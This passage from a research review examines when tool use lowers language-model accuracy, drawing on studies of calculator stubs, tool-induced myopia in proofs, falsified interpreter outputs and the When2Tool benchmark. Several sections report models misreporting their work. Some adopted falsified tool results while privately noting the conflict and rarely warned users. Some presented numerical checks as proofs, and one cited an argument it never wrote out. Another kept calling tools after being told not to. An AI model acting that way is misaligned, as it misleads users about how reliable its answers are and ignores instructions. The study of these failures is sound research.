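The protocol figure, measured with a stub tool that doesn't work, probably overstates the harm of the calling format. The tool agent's prompt required the calculator for all arithmetic and prohibited computing "in your head". If the agent with the stub had the same prompt, it could not solve the problem without breaking its instructions.

Any harm done by the stub lowers the score in the third condition, which makes the protocol look worse and execution look better by the same amount. These errors cancel when the two terms are added, so the net loss measures the effect of giving a working calculator to a model whose prompt is already in tool-calling style. That effect is −32.76 points for Qwen3-4B, −10.16 for GPT-4.1-mini and only −2.80 for Qwen3-32B.

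Most of Qwen3-32B's net loss therefore came from the format, even though the researchers identify the protocol as the largest source of errors for all three models. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) also found this model sensitive to format. Its accuracy fell by an average of 5.8 points across three benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic when the prompt asked for a structured format such as JSON. Models recovered most of such losses when they could reason freely first and then reformat the answer.

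### Room to reason before the call

The two prompts also differ in when the model reasons. In the plain condition, the model writes out its calculation before its answer. The tool agent's final output lists the relevant evidence, then the answer, then a brief explanation. In the tool runs that the researchers describe in detail, the first step also had to be a tool call, so the model may have had to choose an expression before working through the problem in words.

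In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 hard mathematics problems. The model solved 60% in free text. When it had to submit its answer through a function call, it wrote almost nothing except the call and solved 10%. When it could reason in one round and submit in the next, it solved 59%. The function only received the answer and calculated nothing, so the whole drop came from how the model had to respond.

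If the same thing happened with the calculator, an agent could avoid much of the tax by reasoning in words before each call, as the smolagents prompt already requires.

Two other results suggest that tools can displace useful reasoning. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), adding tools cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning by 31% and its accuracy on mathematics by 4.13 points, while GPT-OSS-20B reasoned almost as much with tools as without them and gained 3.96 points. In *PyraMathBench* (2026), Qwen-2.5 did slightly worse on word problems with tools, which the paper attributes to badly formed calls, longer contexts and needless calls on simple questions.

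### A test in which calling was optional

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) provides an independent check. The researchers gave six open models real tools, stub tools that always returned "no information", or no tools, and let the models decide whether to call a tool.

One set of questions was about financial tables. The tools could list the row labels, return a row or column, or evaluate an expression. Because the whole table was in the prompt, the row and column tools could only return values the model already had. The models didn't write code, but these lookups are very similar to running code to parse data already in the context. The other set came from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition math problems, and for these the models had a calculator and an equation solver.

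| Model | Tables, no tools | Tables, real tools | Tables, stubs | Maths, no tools | Maths, real tools | Maths, stubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 62% | 54% | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 57% | 53% | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 22% | 19% | 56% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71% | 61% | 29% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74% | 46% | 45% | 77% | 68% | 65% |
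| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74% | 70% | 68% | 80% | 64% | 65% |

All six models did worse on the tables with real tools than without tools, and four did worse on the mathematics, so the tax does not come only from compulsory calls. However, the tool loop limited each step to 256 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short.

Real tools beat stubs by at most 10 points in every case except Gemma on the tables, compared with 21 to 28 points in the calculator study. One would expect this smaller gap if models that are free to calculate for themselves lose less when a tool is useless.

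In 17% to 68% of their attempts at table questions, four of the models kept calling the empty stub tools until they had used all six permitted calls. This is another reason not to treat a stub as a pure measure of the calling format's effect.

Tools helped when they gave the answer directly. On questions about molecules, such as how many non-hydrogen atoms a molecule contains, the models scored 46% to 57% by reasoning and 75% to 100% with tools. The prompt included the molecule's formula or structure, but a program could analyse it more reliably than the models.

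### The loss without distractors

The calculator paper presents its finding as one about distracting text, arguing that when a prompt contains it, the gains from tools often do not make up for the accuracy lost by adding them. But its detailed results show a larger loss on the original problems, which had no added sentences.

| Model | Loss on original problems | Average loss with added sentences |
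|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.8 points | 31.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 points | 15.5 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.8 points | 13.2 points |

The gap narrowed because the added sentences made plain reasoning less accurate and had little effect on the tool agents. GPT-4.1-mini's score without tools fell from 93.2% to an average of 90.1%, while its score with the calculator rose from 75.4% to 76.9%.

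In another condition, the researchers removed the distractors, leaving only the relevant evidence. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose by 4 points, and the other two models' scores changed by less than one point. Distraction therefore can't explain most of the tool-use tax, which also applies to problems without distractors.

### Capability overlap

The researchers explain the net loss through capability overlap, the share of the tool's apparent successes that the model could also have achieved by plain reasoning. They first take all the answers that were right with the working calculator and wrong with the stub, and then count how many were also right without a tool:

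capability overlap = answers right with the calculator, wrong with the stub and right by plain reasoning ÷ answers right with the calculator and wrong with the stub

On GSM8K, the overlap was 603 ÷ 673 = 89.6% for Qwen3-4B, 629 ÷ 669 = 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 744 ÷ 780 = 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. By this measure, the calculator was essential for only 70, 40 and 36 of each model's 2,500 answers, respectively. The researchers conclude that when a tool mostly duplicates what a model can already do, its benefits are largely redundant, but using it still reduces accuracy.

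This is a useful way to describe an unnecessary tool, but the ratios are high partly because the problems are easy. Plain reasoning solved 85% to 91% of the GSM8K questions, so a random selection of them would show an overlap of about that size. The measure also depends on the stub, because the stub determines which answers count as the tool's successes.

On HotPotQA, overlap was 88.0% for Qwen3-4B, 67.2% for Qwen3-32B and 56.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. The last two are well below those models' overall accuracy without tools, so the tool helped them disproportionately on questions they found hard. These figures are based on fewer than 60 answers each.

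### How the agents failed

The researchers sorted the tool agents' errors on GSM8K by what went wrong. Depending on the model, the agent did too little computation in 51% to 70% of them, shifted to the wrong evidence in 16% to 24%, and had a plan that didn't match the problem in 9% to 16%. GPT-4.1-mini also failed to use the calculator's result properly in 16% of its errors, compared with 1% to 3% for the Qwen models.

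The researchers trace 70% to 79% of all the errors to the format, the protocol or the use of the calculator, because the same models had solved most of these problems without a tool. Too little computation therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents needed a larger budget. The researchers count the remaining errors as genuine failures, since the models also got those problems wrong with plain reasoning.

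In one condition, the calculator was set to return the correct final answer whatever the model typed. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2% in this condition, compared with 90.7% without a tool. The model may have used the calculator for an intermediate step and mistaken the final answer for that step's result. For example, if it entered 48 ÷ 2 to find Natalia's May sales and received 72, the total for both months, it might have added April's 48 again.

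### G-STEP

G-STEP is a gate designed to reduce these errors. When the agent tries to give its final answer, a small classifier estimates the probability that it should continue. The classifier uses 120 features of the agent's progress, such as how much of its budget remains and whether its reasoning contains signs of uncertainty. If the probability is at least 5%, the agent has to recheck the evidence and use the calculator again. A second version also prompts the agent to reason in words before the next calculation.

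The researchers trained the gate on half of the GSM8K problems and tested it on the other half:

- Qwen3-4B rose from 50.64% to 69.12%, and to 74.88% with the request to reason in words. Plain reasoning scored 82.64%.
- Qwen3-32B rose from 73.28% to 77.04%, and to 77.44% with the request. Plain reasoning scored 91.20%.
- GPT-4.1-mini recovered only about 5% of its 13-point gap.

On HotPotQA, the gate added 1.8 points for Qwen3-4B and nothing for Qwen3-32B.

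G-STEP deals with the effects of an unnecessary tool by making the agent use it more. Even with G-STEP, all three models did better on GSM8K without a calculator, which would also have avoided the extra calls. Removing only the calls that don't help is harder. Sun and colleagues found that prompts discouraging tool use also suppress necessary calls.

### Stronger models and harder problems

The three models in the calculator study are small or date from 2025, and GSM8K is easy even for them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left GSM8K out of their tests because Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 already scored 95% and 97% on it. With scores that high, a tool can raise accuracy by only a few points but could lower it by many. No one appears to have repeated the study's four conditions with frontier models.

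Tools can instead help the same models when the calculations are harder. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), agents had to reach joint decisions, and mathematical tools substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B in most scenarios. GPT-5.1 gained little, partly because it tended to ignore the tool's solution and calculate its own.

Several tests with stronger models also show large gains on problems that are hard to solve in words:

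- In *MathConstraint* (2026), which uses combinatorial problems, access to Python raised GPT-5.5 from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18.5% to 70.5%.
- In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), an algebra system improved every model, by 9.7 points on average. Token use rose by a factor of between 4.5 and 99.
- In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a chemistry simulator added 15 to 41.5 points for five models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview instead fell from 40.5% to 23.5%, largely because it often failed to give any answer.

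Tool use introduces some errors even when the tool is clearly worth using. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), twelve models solved 17% to 42% of long permutation problems by reasoning and 76% to 94% with an exact solver. Since the solver made no mistakes, the failures on the remaining 6% to 24% of problems came from the exchange between model and tool, for example when a model miscopied the problem. The smaller models made more of these errors, with Qwen-2.5-7B failing on 24% of the problems and o3-mini on 6%.

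For easier problems, the evidence on stronger models is mostly about output format. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average when asked for structured output. Fan found that requiring answers in JSON had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 96.2% to 91.0%. That is a net loss of seven problems out of 133, which chance could explain.

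Models also differ in how much accuracy they lose when given a tool they don't need. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on facts in its weights fell from 99.8% to 65.6%, while Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised accuracy by up to 45.6 points but also reduced tool use on some questions that needed the tool.

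## Tool-induced myopia: mathematical arguments replaced by computation

A code interpreter can make a model's answers more accurate while weakening its reasoning. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this tool-induced myopia, the narrowing of a model's reasoning to what its tool can compute. They tested seven models on competition mathematics, with and without an interpreter. The models ran real Python, and the context contained each problem in full. But the code was often useful, so the results show how code affects the reasoning around it and are only indirect evidence about unnecessary code steps.

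A solution shows tool-induced myopia if it lists cases instead of giving the proof the problem calls for, skips derivations it needs, treats successful checks as a guarantee, or stops as soon as the code returns a plausible result. Using code for an exact calculation, such as a determinant, doesn't count if the solution also gives the derivation.

### The problem set

The researchers built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 problems selected from 3,472 in four collections. They kept a problem only if GPT-5 judged that Python would help to solve it but could not solve it alone. About 86% of the problems came from Omni-Math, an olympiad-level collection, and had a difficulty rating of at least 5 out of 10. The researchers used 1,000 problems for testing and the rest for training.

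Two of the researchers labelled 40 problems themselves to check the filter. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it had marked as suitable, so perhaps a quarter of the set doesn't clearly fit the description.

### A search in place of a proof

In the main example that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give, four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are zero or greater and add up to 4. The model has to find the smallest possible value of

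*a*/(*b*³ + 4) + *b*/(*c*³ + 4) + *c*/(*d*³ + 4) + *d*/(*a*³ + 4)

The minimum is 2/3, reached when *a* and *b* are 2 and the other variables are 0. With the interpreter, the model tried two simple patterns by hand, then ran a numerical check that gave 2/3. A second check, which included random samples, found nothing lower, and the model declared 2/3 the global minimum. The code ran correctly and the answer was right, but no number of samples can rule out a smaller value at a point that wasn't tested.

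A proof can rule it out in a few lines. For any nonnegative *b*, *b*³ + 4 is at least 3*b*², which makes the first term at least *a*/4 − *ab*/12. Similar bounds hold for the other three terms, so the four terms sum to at least 1 − (*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)/12. The two brackets add up to 4, so their product is at most 4 and the whole expression is at least 2/3.

Without the interpreter, the same model reasoned first about the cases where no number is zero, then about the cases where at least one is. The paper presents this as the sounder solution, but the abridged version it prints also seems to have a gap, because when no number is zero it considers only the point where all four numbers equal 1.

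Another example shows how code and argument can work together. The task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two numbers, plus the product of two others, equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and concluded that this "strongly suggests" there are no others. A short argument proves that no such set starts above 6. If the set starts at *n*, the two products on one side add up to at least *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), while the product on the other side is at most (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5). The first quantity is larger whenever *n* is above 6. A program that checks starting points 1 to 6 completes the proof.

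### Four measures of a solution

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored the solutions in four ways:

- Final accuracy is the share of problems with the right answer.
- Win rate comes from a direct comparison. GPT-5 reads a model's solutions with and without tools, marks each for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic, and picks the better one.
- Miss rate is the number of steps in the reference solution that the model's solution lacks, divided by the number of steps in the reference. GPT-5 judges this too.
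- The step-level score comes from a small model trained on about 800,000 annotated steps of mathematical reasoning to recognise faulty ones.

The last three measures cover only problems with a correct final answer. Each table cell gives the figure without tools, then the figure with tools.

| Model | Final accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) | Miss rate (%) | Step-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 58.6 → 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
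| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 54.4 → 45.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 56.0 → 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 52.7 → 47.3 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 54.6 → 45.4 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
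| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 52.4 → 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, the models solved more problems with the interpreter but wrote somewhat weaker solutions. The change in miss rate was small, since 2.6 points is about a quarter of a step in a ten-step reference solution. Even without tools, the solutions lacked almost half the reference steps, partly because a valid solution can take a different route. The researchers think their measures and filter understate the effect.

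Claude Opus 4 is a clear exception. GPT-5 preferred Opus 4's solutions with tools by 58.6% to 41.3%, a gap as large as GPT-4.1-mini's in the opposite direction. It also narrowly preferred o4-mini's solutions with tools. Opus 4 and o4-mini gained the most accuracy from the interpreter. But Opus 4 also had the largest fall in step-level score, about 20 points, so its reasoning got better by one measure and worse by another.

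The step-level score is probably the less reliable of the two. Without tools, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0 and GPT-5 scored 57.5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such scorers perform poorly on long, complex reasoning. The win rate has a weakness too, because GPT-5 judged its own solutions and those of three other OpenAI models.

Scoring only correct answers may also have distorted the comparison. o4-mini solved many more problems with tools than without. If each version's miss rate and step-level score cover all the problems it solved, the version with tools was also scored on extra problems that were probably harder.

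### More calls and different errors

The more often a model called the interpreter, the less coherent its reasoning became. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take this to mean that heavier tool use makes the myopia worse. But the models chose how often to run code, so a hard problem may lead to both more calls and a weaker argument. Opus 4 ran code on more of the problems than GPT-5 did (99.8% versus 73.7%), yet the judge preferred Opus 4's solutions with tools to those it wrote without them, and had the opposite preference for GPT-5.

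The share of missing steps did not correlate significantly with either the number of lines in a program or the number of paths through it. Missing steps were therefore about as likely to accompany a short program as a long one.

The interpreter also changed the kinds of mistakes models made. GPT-5, again as judge, found fewer algebra and arithmetic errors when models had tools. But for nearly all models, it found more unjustified leaps, unproven assumptions and unsuitable strategies, and the share of solutions with no errors fell.

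Two of the researchers then read a sample of the tool-assisted solutions by hand. They considered only solutions that had the right answer, lost the comparison with the tool-free version and contained at least one step that the scorer had flagged. From these they took the ten with the most missing steps for each model. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of the sample, or about 38 of 70, so nearly half of the most suspicious solutions did not show it. Because they picked the worst cases, this rate is a poor guide to how common the problem is overall.

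Weaker models' solutions often marked the shortcut with a phrase such as "one checks numerically". GPT-5 tended to replace a derivation with the code's result without mentioning it. On a problem about the longest path for a restricted chess king on a 7 × 7 board, one o4-mini solution cited a "sharper" counting argument for a limit of 43 cells but never wrote the argument out.

### Whether it matters when the answer is right

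A numerical search may be enough for someone who only wants the minimum of an expression, as long as the model describes it as one, but not for a student or mathematician who needs to know why the answer is right. *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a summary by the researchers' employer, Megagon Labs, adds that a system that can't explain its decisions is harder to trust and debug.

Mistakes are also harder to catch when a solution gives little reasoning. If the search over six consecutive integers had stopped at 5, it would have missed the set that starts at 6, and readers could not have found the error from the written solution.

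There are two reasons to be less concerned. First, the study scored the solutions models presented, but models such as o4-mini and GPT-5 reason at length in hidden text before answering, so a thin solution may come from fuller reasoning. Second, exploring with code can be a good way to find an idea. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that an interpreter lets a model use strategies that would be impossible or far too long to carry out in words, and that this helps even on problems that require abstract insight.

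A tool's effect on reasoning depends largely on how the model uses it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking using Python to check conclusions it had already reached by reasoning. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had little training with Python tools, and access to one led it into a long, incorrect solution to a competition problem.

Reporting a landing time takes almost no reasoning, so an agent that runs code to do it has little reasoning to skip. The risk is greater when the agent must judge whether the connection is still possible, because a model that attends only to what code can compute may overlook the change of terminal. This is an extrapolation from the mathematics, since Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did not test such questions.

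### Treating the tool as an aid

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one adds a sentence after each problem, asking the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to "derive the solution through mathematical reasoning".

The other is preference training, which adjusts a model using pairs of responses, one marked as better. The researchers made the pairs from PYMATH's training problems in three steps:

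1. GPT-4.1 solved a problem with the added sentence in its prompt. This was the preferred solution.
2. GPT-4.1 then rewrote a passage that followed a block of code, so that it relied on the program's output and skipped some of the reasoning. This was the rejected solution.
3. The researchers kept a pair only if both solutions had the same intermediate and final results, so that the training would reward better reasoning and not better answers.

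| GPT-4.1 | Final accuracy (%) | Wins against ordinary tool use (%) | Miss rate (%) | Step-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 24.6 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 88.6 |
| Ordinary tool use | 27.0 | – | 49.9 | 85.9 |
| With the added sentence | 25.1 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 82.9 |
| After preference training | 27.6 | 58.2 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The added sentence slightly improved the arguments, according to the judge, but eliminated about four fifths of the accuracy gained from the interpreter. Preference training did better, winning 58.2% of the comparisons with ordinary tool use and reducing the miss rate below the level without tools. Its gain in accuracy was only six problems in 1,000, which could be chance.

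Both remedies lowered the step-level score. This may not matter if the score is unreliable, but then it is hard to count the score as evidence for the original problem. The rejected solutions may also have partly taught GPT-4.1 to avoid certain wording, because the instructions for writing them suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests". The researchers did not test either remedy on another model.

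### Correct answers lost after a tool call

In the cases so far, models reached the right answer with thin reasoning. Tools can also cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-397B 11,572 questions about images, with and without tools for searching the web, opening pages and running Python. Tools raised accuracy on all six benchmarks, but the model still answered 9.7% of the questions correctly without tools and incorrectly with them. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

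With tools, the model also wrote 60% to 90% less reasoning in each turn that contained reasoning. Pan and colleagues caution that shorter reasoning doesn't by itself explain the wrong answers. As a remedy, they gave the model an additional optional action that starts a separate call without tools to look at the image again and weigh the evidence collected so far. This raised accuracy by 1.3 to 7.5 points over ordinary tool use and used only about 5% more reasoning tokens. Telling the model to think more before acting made almost no difference on one benchmark and lowered accuracy on two others.

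*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026) tested what happens when a tool's result is wrong. The study gave 14 models a web search, a subagent that summarised documents, and a code interpreter, and secretly altered what each tool returned.

The interpreter test had 300 calculations, 50 each of addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. A model wrote a program, which ran normally, and the researchers then multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. In the main condition, this changed the number's size to between half and double the original, and reversed its sign in half the problems. For example, the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is about 7.05, but an altered output might give 9.87.

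The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the final answer used the false result. The override rate is the same share, restricted to problems the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without a tool.

| Tool | Average accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

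About a third of the time, models with the interpreter accepted a false output in place of an answer they could have worked out themselves. This override rate ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4 nano. It was 50.9% when the output kept its sign and 15.5% when the sign was reversed. Models rejected larger errors more often, but the override rate was still 22.7% when the output was wrong by a factor of between 2 and 101.

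The prompt partly explains this, because it told the models to use the tool to solve the problem. A model that gave its own answer instead of the tool's would have gone against that instruction. The researchers also ran the interpreter test on seven models, using arithmetic word problems with large numbers, and found an average override rate of 21.4%.

When six of the models received the same false results from the user instead of the interpreter, the override rate fell from 39.4% to 0.2%. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool, so greater trust in code may not explain the whole gap. Web search and the subagent showed no such drop.

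Models often mentioned a problem in their reasoning but rarely warned the user. Two Qwen models whose full reasoning was available mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the interpreter runs in which they adopted the false result, and mentioned the correct value in 73% and 64% of these runs. One model warned the user in none of its 355 such runs, and the other in 12 of 173.

Real interpreters rarely change a program's output, but a faulty program has much the same effect. For example, if a parser extracts the old arrival time from the flight notice, the model might pass that time on to the user even though it could have read the new one. Yang, Song and colleagues did not test this. Their models had to calculate the correct value, whereas an agent with the notice in its context can reread it.

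The largest models may be less vulnerable, but the evidence covers only web search. On 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had override rates of 33% to 40%, compared with an average of 56% for the original 14 models on the full set of questions.

Yang, Song and colleagues also instructed the models to run a different kind of check whenever a result conflicted with what they knew or could derive. With the interpreter, the instruction reduced the average adoption rate of six models from 40.2% to 30.4%, and the models remained almost perfectly accurate when the output was correct. Most of the improvement came from a few models. GPT-5.4 nano's rate fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Gemma 4 31B's stayed at about 20%.

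Preference training was less effective. Training three models on pairs in which the better response resisted a false search result reduced adoption of false results by between one and five points. The model with the largest reduction also became slightly less accurate when the search results were correct.

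## When2Tool: prompts that discourage tool calls, and a probe that predicts need

The simplest way to prevent unnecessary tool calls is to tell the model to make fewer. In May 2026, Sun and colleagues published When2Tool, a benchmark that measures how well such instructions work. They also tried to predict from a model's internal state whether it needs a tool.

### Tasks with and without a need for tools

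When2Tool has 2,700 test tasks spread over 18 environments, each with its own tools. Most tasks ask for a single result, and 450 are chains of three steps in which each step depends on the one before. The environments cover Sun and colleagues' three kinds of need:

- Scale: an easy task is to add 20 and 20, and a hard one is to multiply numbers in the billions.
- Knowledge: an easy task asks for the capital of France, and a hard one asks for the year of an invented treaty that only the tool's database contains.
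- Execution: an easy task is to insert a number into a list of three, and a hard one is to sort a table of large numbers along its rows or columns.

The execution tasks give the model all the information it needs, so they come closest to cases where the values are already visible. One easy example asks what a Python search for digits returns when applied to the string "abc123def456", where the answer, "123" and "456", is visible in the string. Another execution environment gives the model a Python interpreter and asks for the output of short programs, such as one that prints 2 + 3. Most of the other tools are narrower, such as a calculator or a date function. Sun and colleagues break down their results by difficulty but pool the three kinds of need, so the scores do not show how often models ran code on the execution tasks.

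The tests covered four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. Without tools, the models solved on average 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. Qwen3-1.7B failed 63% of the easy tasks without tools, so a tool call is sometimes necessary even on an easy task.

Even so, some models clearly called tools too often. On the 750 easy single-step tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls when the prompt gave no instruction about tool use. If the model had needed a tool for every task, 800 calls would have been enough, including a second call on 50 tasks to open a document after searching for it. At least 682 calls were therefore surplus, and the model could solve about three quarters of the easy tasks without a tool.

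### Five instructions about tool use

Sun and colleagues ran each model with five versions of the prompt. One required tool use, and the default left it optional. The other three allowed tools "only if necessary", described them as "expensive, use sparingly", or told the model "do not use any tools". The table shows the number of calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks, followed by accuracy, for five of the six models.

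| Model | Default | "Only if necessary" | "Use sparingly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 (89.2%) | 1,852 (85.7%) | 484 (70.7%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 (93.7%) | 2,175 (93.5%) | 1,020 (77.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 (94.1%) | 2,394 (93.5%) | 1,912 (93.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 (79.5%) | 3,548 (77.7%) | 2,868 (81.4%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 (83.1%) | 3,988 (84.4%) | 3,431 (84.2%) |

The instruction "only if necessary" reduced tool calls by an average of 0.06 per task, an effect Sun and colleagues describe as almost nil. It had almost no effect on the two larger Qwen models, but Qwen3-4B made 13% fewer calls and lost 3.5 points of accuracy. The smolagents prompt contains a similar rule, which is unlikely to do much by itself.

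"Use sparingly" had a much larger effect, and three of the Qwen models lost between 16 and 19 points. To measure what the savings cost, Sun and colleagues divide the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved per task:

cost per saved call = change in accuracy ÷ calls saved per task

On medium tasks, the instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 20.7 points and saved 0.86 calls per task, so the model lost about 24.1 correct answers for every 100 calls it skipped (20.7 ÷ 0.86). The loss per 100 skipped calls was 17.3 correct answers on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones.

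Averaged over the six models, the instruction removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. The models cut more calls where tools mattered less, but they also skipped many they needed. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that such prompts reduce calls indiscriminately is therefore a little too strong. A skipped call does more harm on a hard task because the model is more likely to have needed it, so some difference in harm between easy and hard tasks would appear even if the model chose well.

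For Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, the effect on accuracy is positive on easy tasks (+3.2) and medium ones (+4.8), and negative on hard ones (−0.5). This is consistent with the model's overall accuracy, which rose from 83.1% to 84.2% while it made 946 fewer calls. Llama-3.1-8B also improved. Both models made more calls than the others by default, and some of those calls probably reduced accuracy.

Qwen3-32B made 451 tool calls even when the prompt told it not to use any tools.

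### Reasoning before the call

Sun and colleagues also told the models to consider, before acting, whether they could solve the task directly. This worked fairly well for the larger Qwen models. With no other instruction about tools, Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, but it had to write extra text for every task.

The same reasoning step lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models wrote that they were going to call a tool but never produced a valid call. With the reasoning step, Llama-3.3-70B scored 42.4% when the prompt made tools mandatory and 54.8% when it forbade them, which is about what the model scored when it had no tools. The drop therefore seems to be a formatting problem, and it is weak evidence of whether the models judged their need for tools correctly. It also heavily affects the six-model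 averages, which make reasoning before acting look worse than it was for Qwen.

### Predicting need from the hidden state

As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict from these numbers whether a model would need a tool:

1. The model answered 900 training tasks without tools. The researchers labelled a tool necessary for each task it got wrong.
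2. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.
3. They trained the probe to predict the label, which takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

AUROC, the reported measure of the probe's quality, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen task that needs a tool a higher score than a randomly chosen task that does not. Chance is 0.5, and the probes reached 0.89 to 0.96. Within a single difficulty level, AUROC was still at least 0.83, so the probes did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

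The Probe&Prefill method uses this prediction to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply. If the predicted need is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from that sentence but can still go against it. Raising the threshold avoids more tool calls but increases the risk to accuracy.

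At a threshold of 0.5, the method reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average, with large differences between models.

| Model | Reduction in calls | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | −4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | −9.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34% | +5.2 |

Without Llama-3.3-70B, the average loss would be 3.1 points. That model's gain is also hard to attribute to the probe. At a threshold of 0.1, the method recommends a tool for most tasks, and at 0.9 it recommends a direct answer for most. Yet the model's accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 89.2% at both settings, and the number of calls changed little. Starting the reply with a sentence about tools seems to have helped, regardless of which sentence was used.

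The Qwen results are better evidence. On Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues compared the probe with simpler signals at about 0.76 calls per task. The probe gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% from asking the model whether it could solve the task without tools and using the probability it assigned to "No". The model's own answer therefore contained much of the same information as the probe, which matters to developers who use closed models and cannot read the hidden states.

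Sun and colleagues also tried the method on factual questions that Qwen3-4B could look up on the web. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, the number of searches fell from 802 to 404, and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. Oddly, telling the model that tool use was mandatory reduced searches further, to 367, and left accuracy at 26.0%. Many of the default searches must have been of little use, since such different changes to the prompt could remove them.

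### What "already know" can mean

The When2Tool probe is a trained classifier that can predict from a model's hidden state, before the model replies, whether it would fail without a tool. This supports a limited version of the claim in the paper's title, that agents "already know when to call tools". It does not show that the model has judged whether it needs a tool, or that it uses this information when deciding whether to call one.

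The probe may also be responding to visible features of the task, such as very long numbers. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B solely to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, accuracy was 84.8% with the original probe and 82.2% with the second. The researchers accept that this small advantage does not rule out reliance on visible features.

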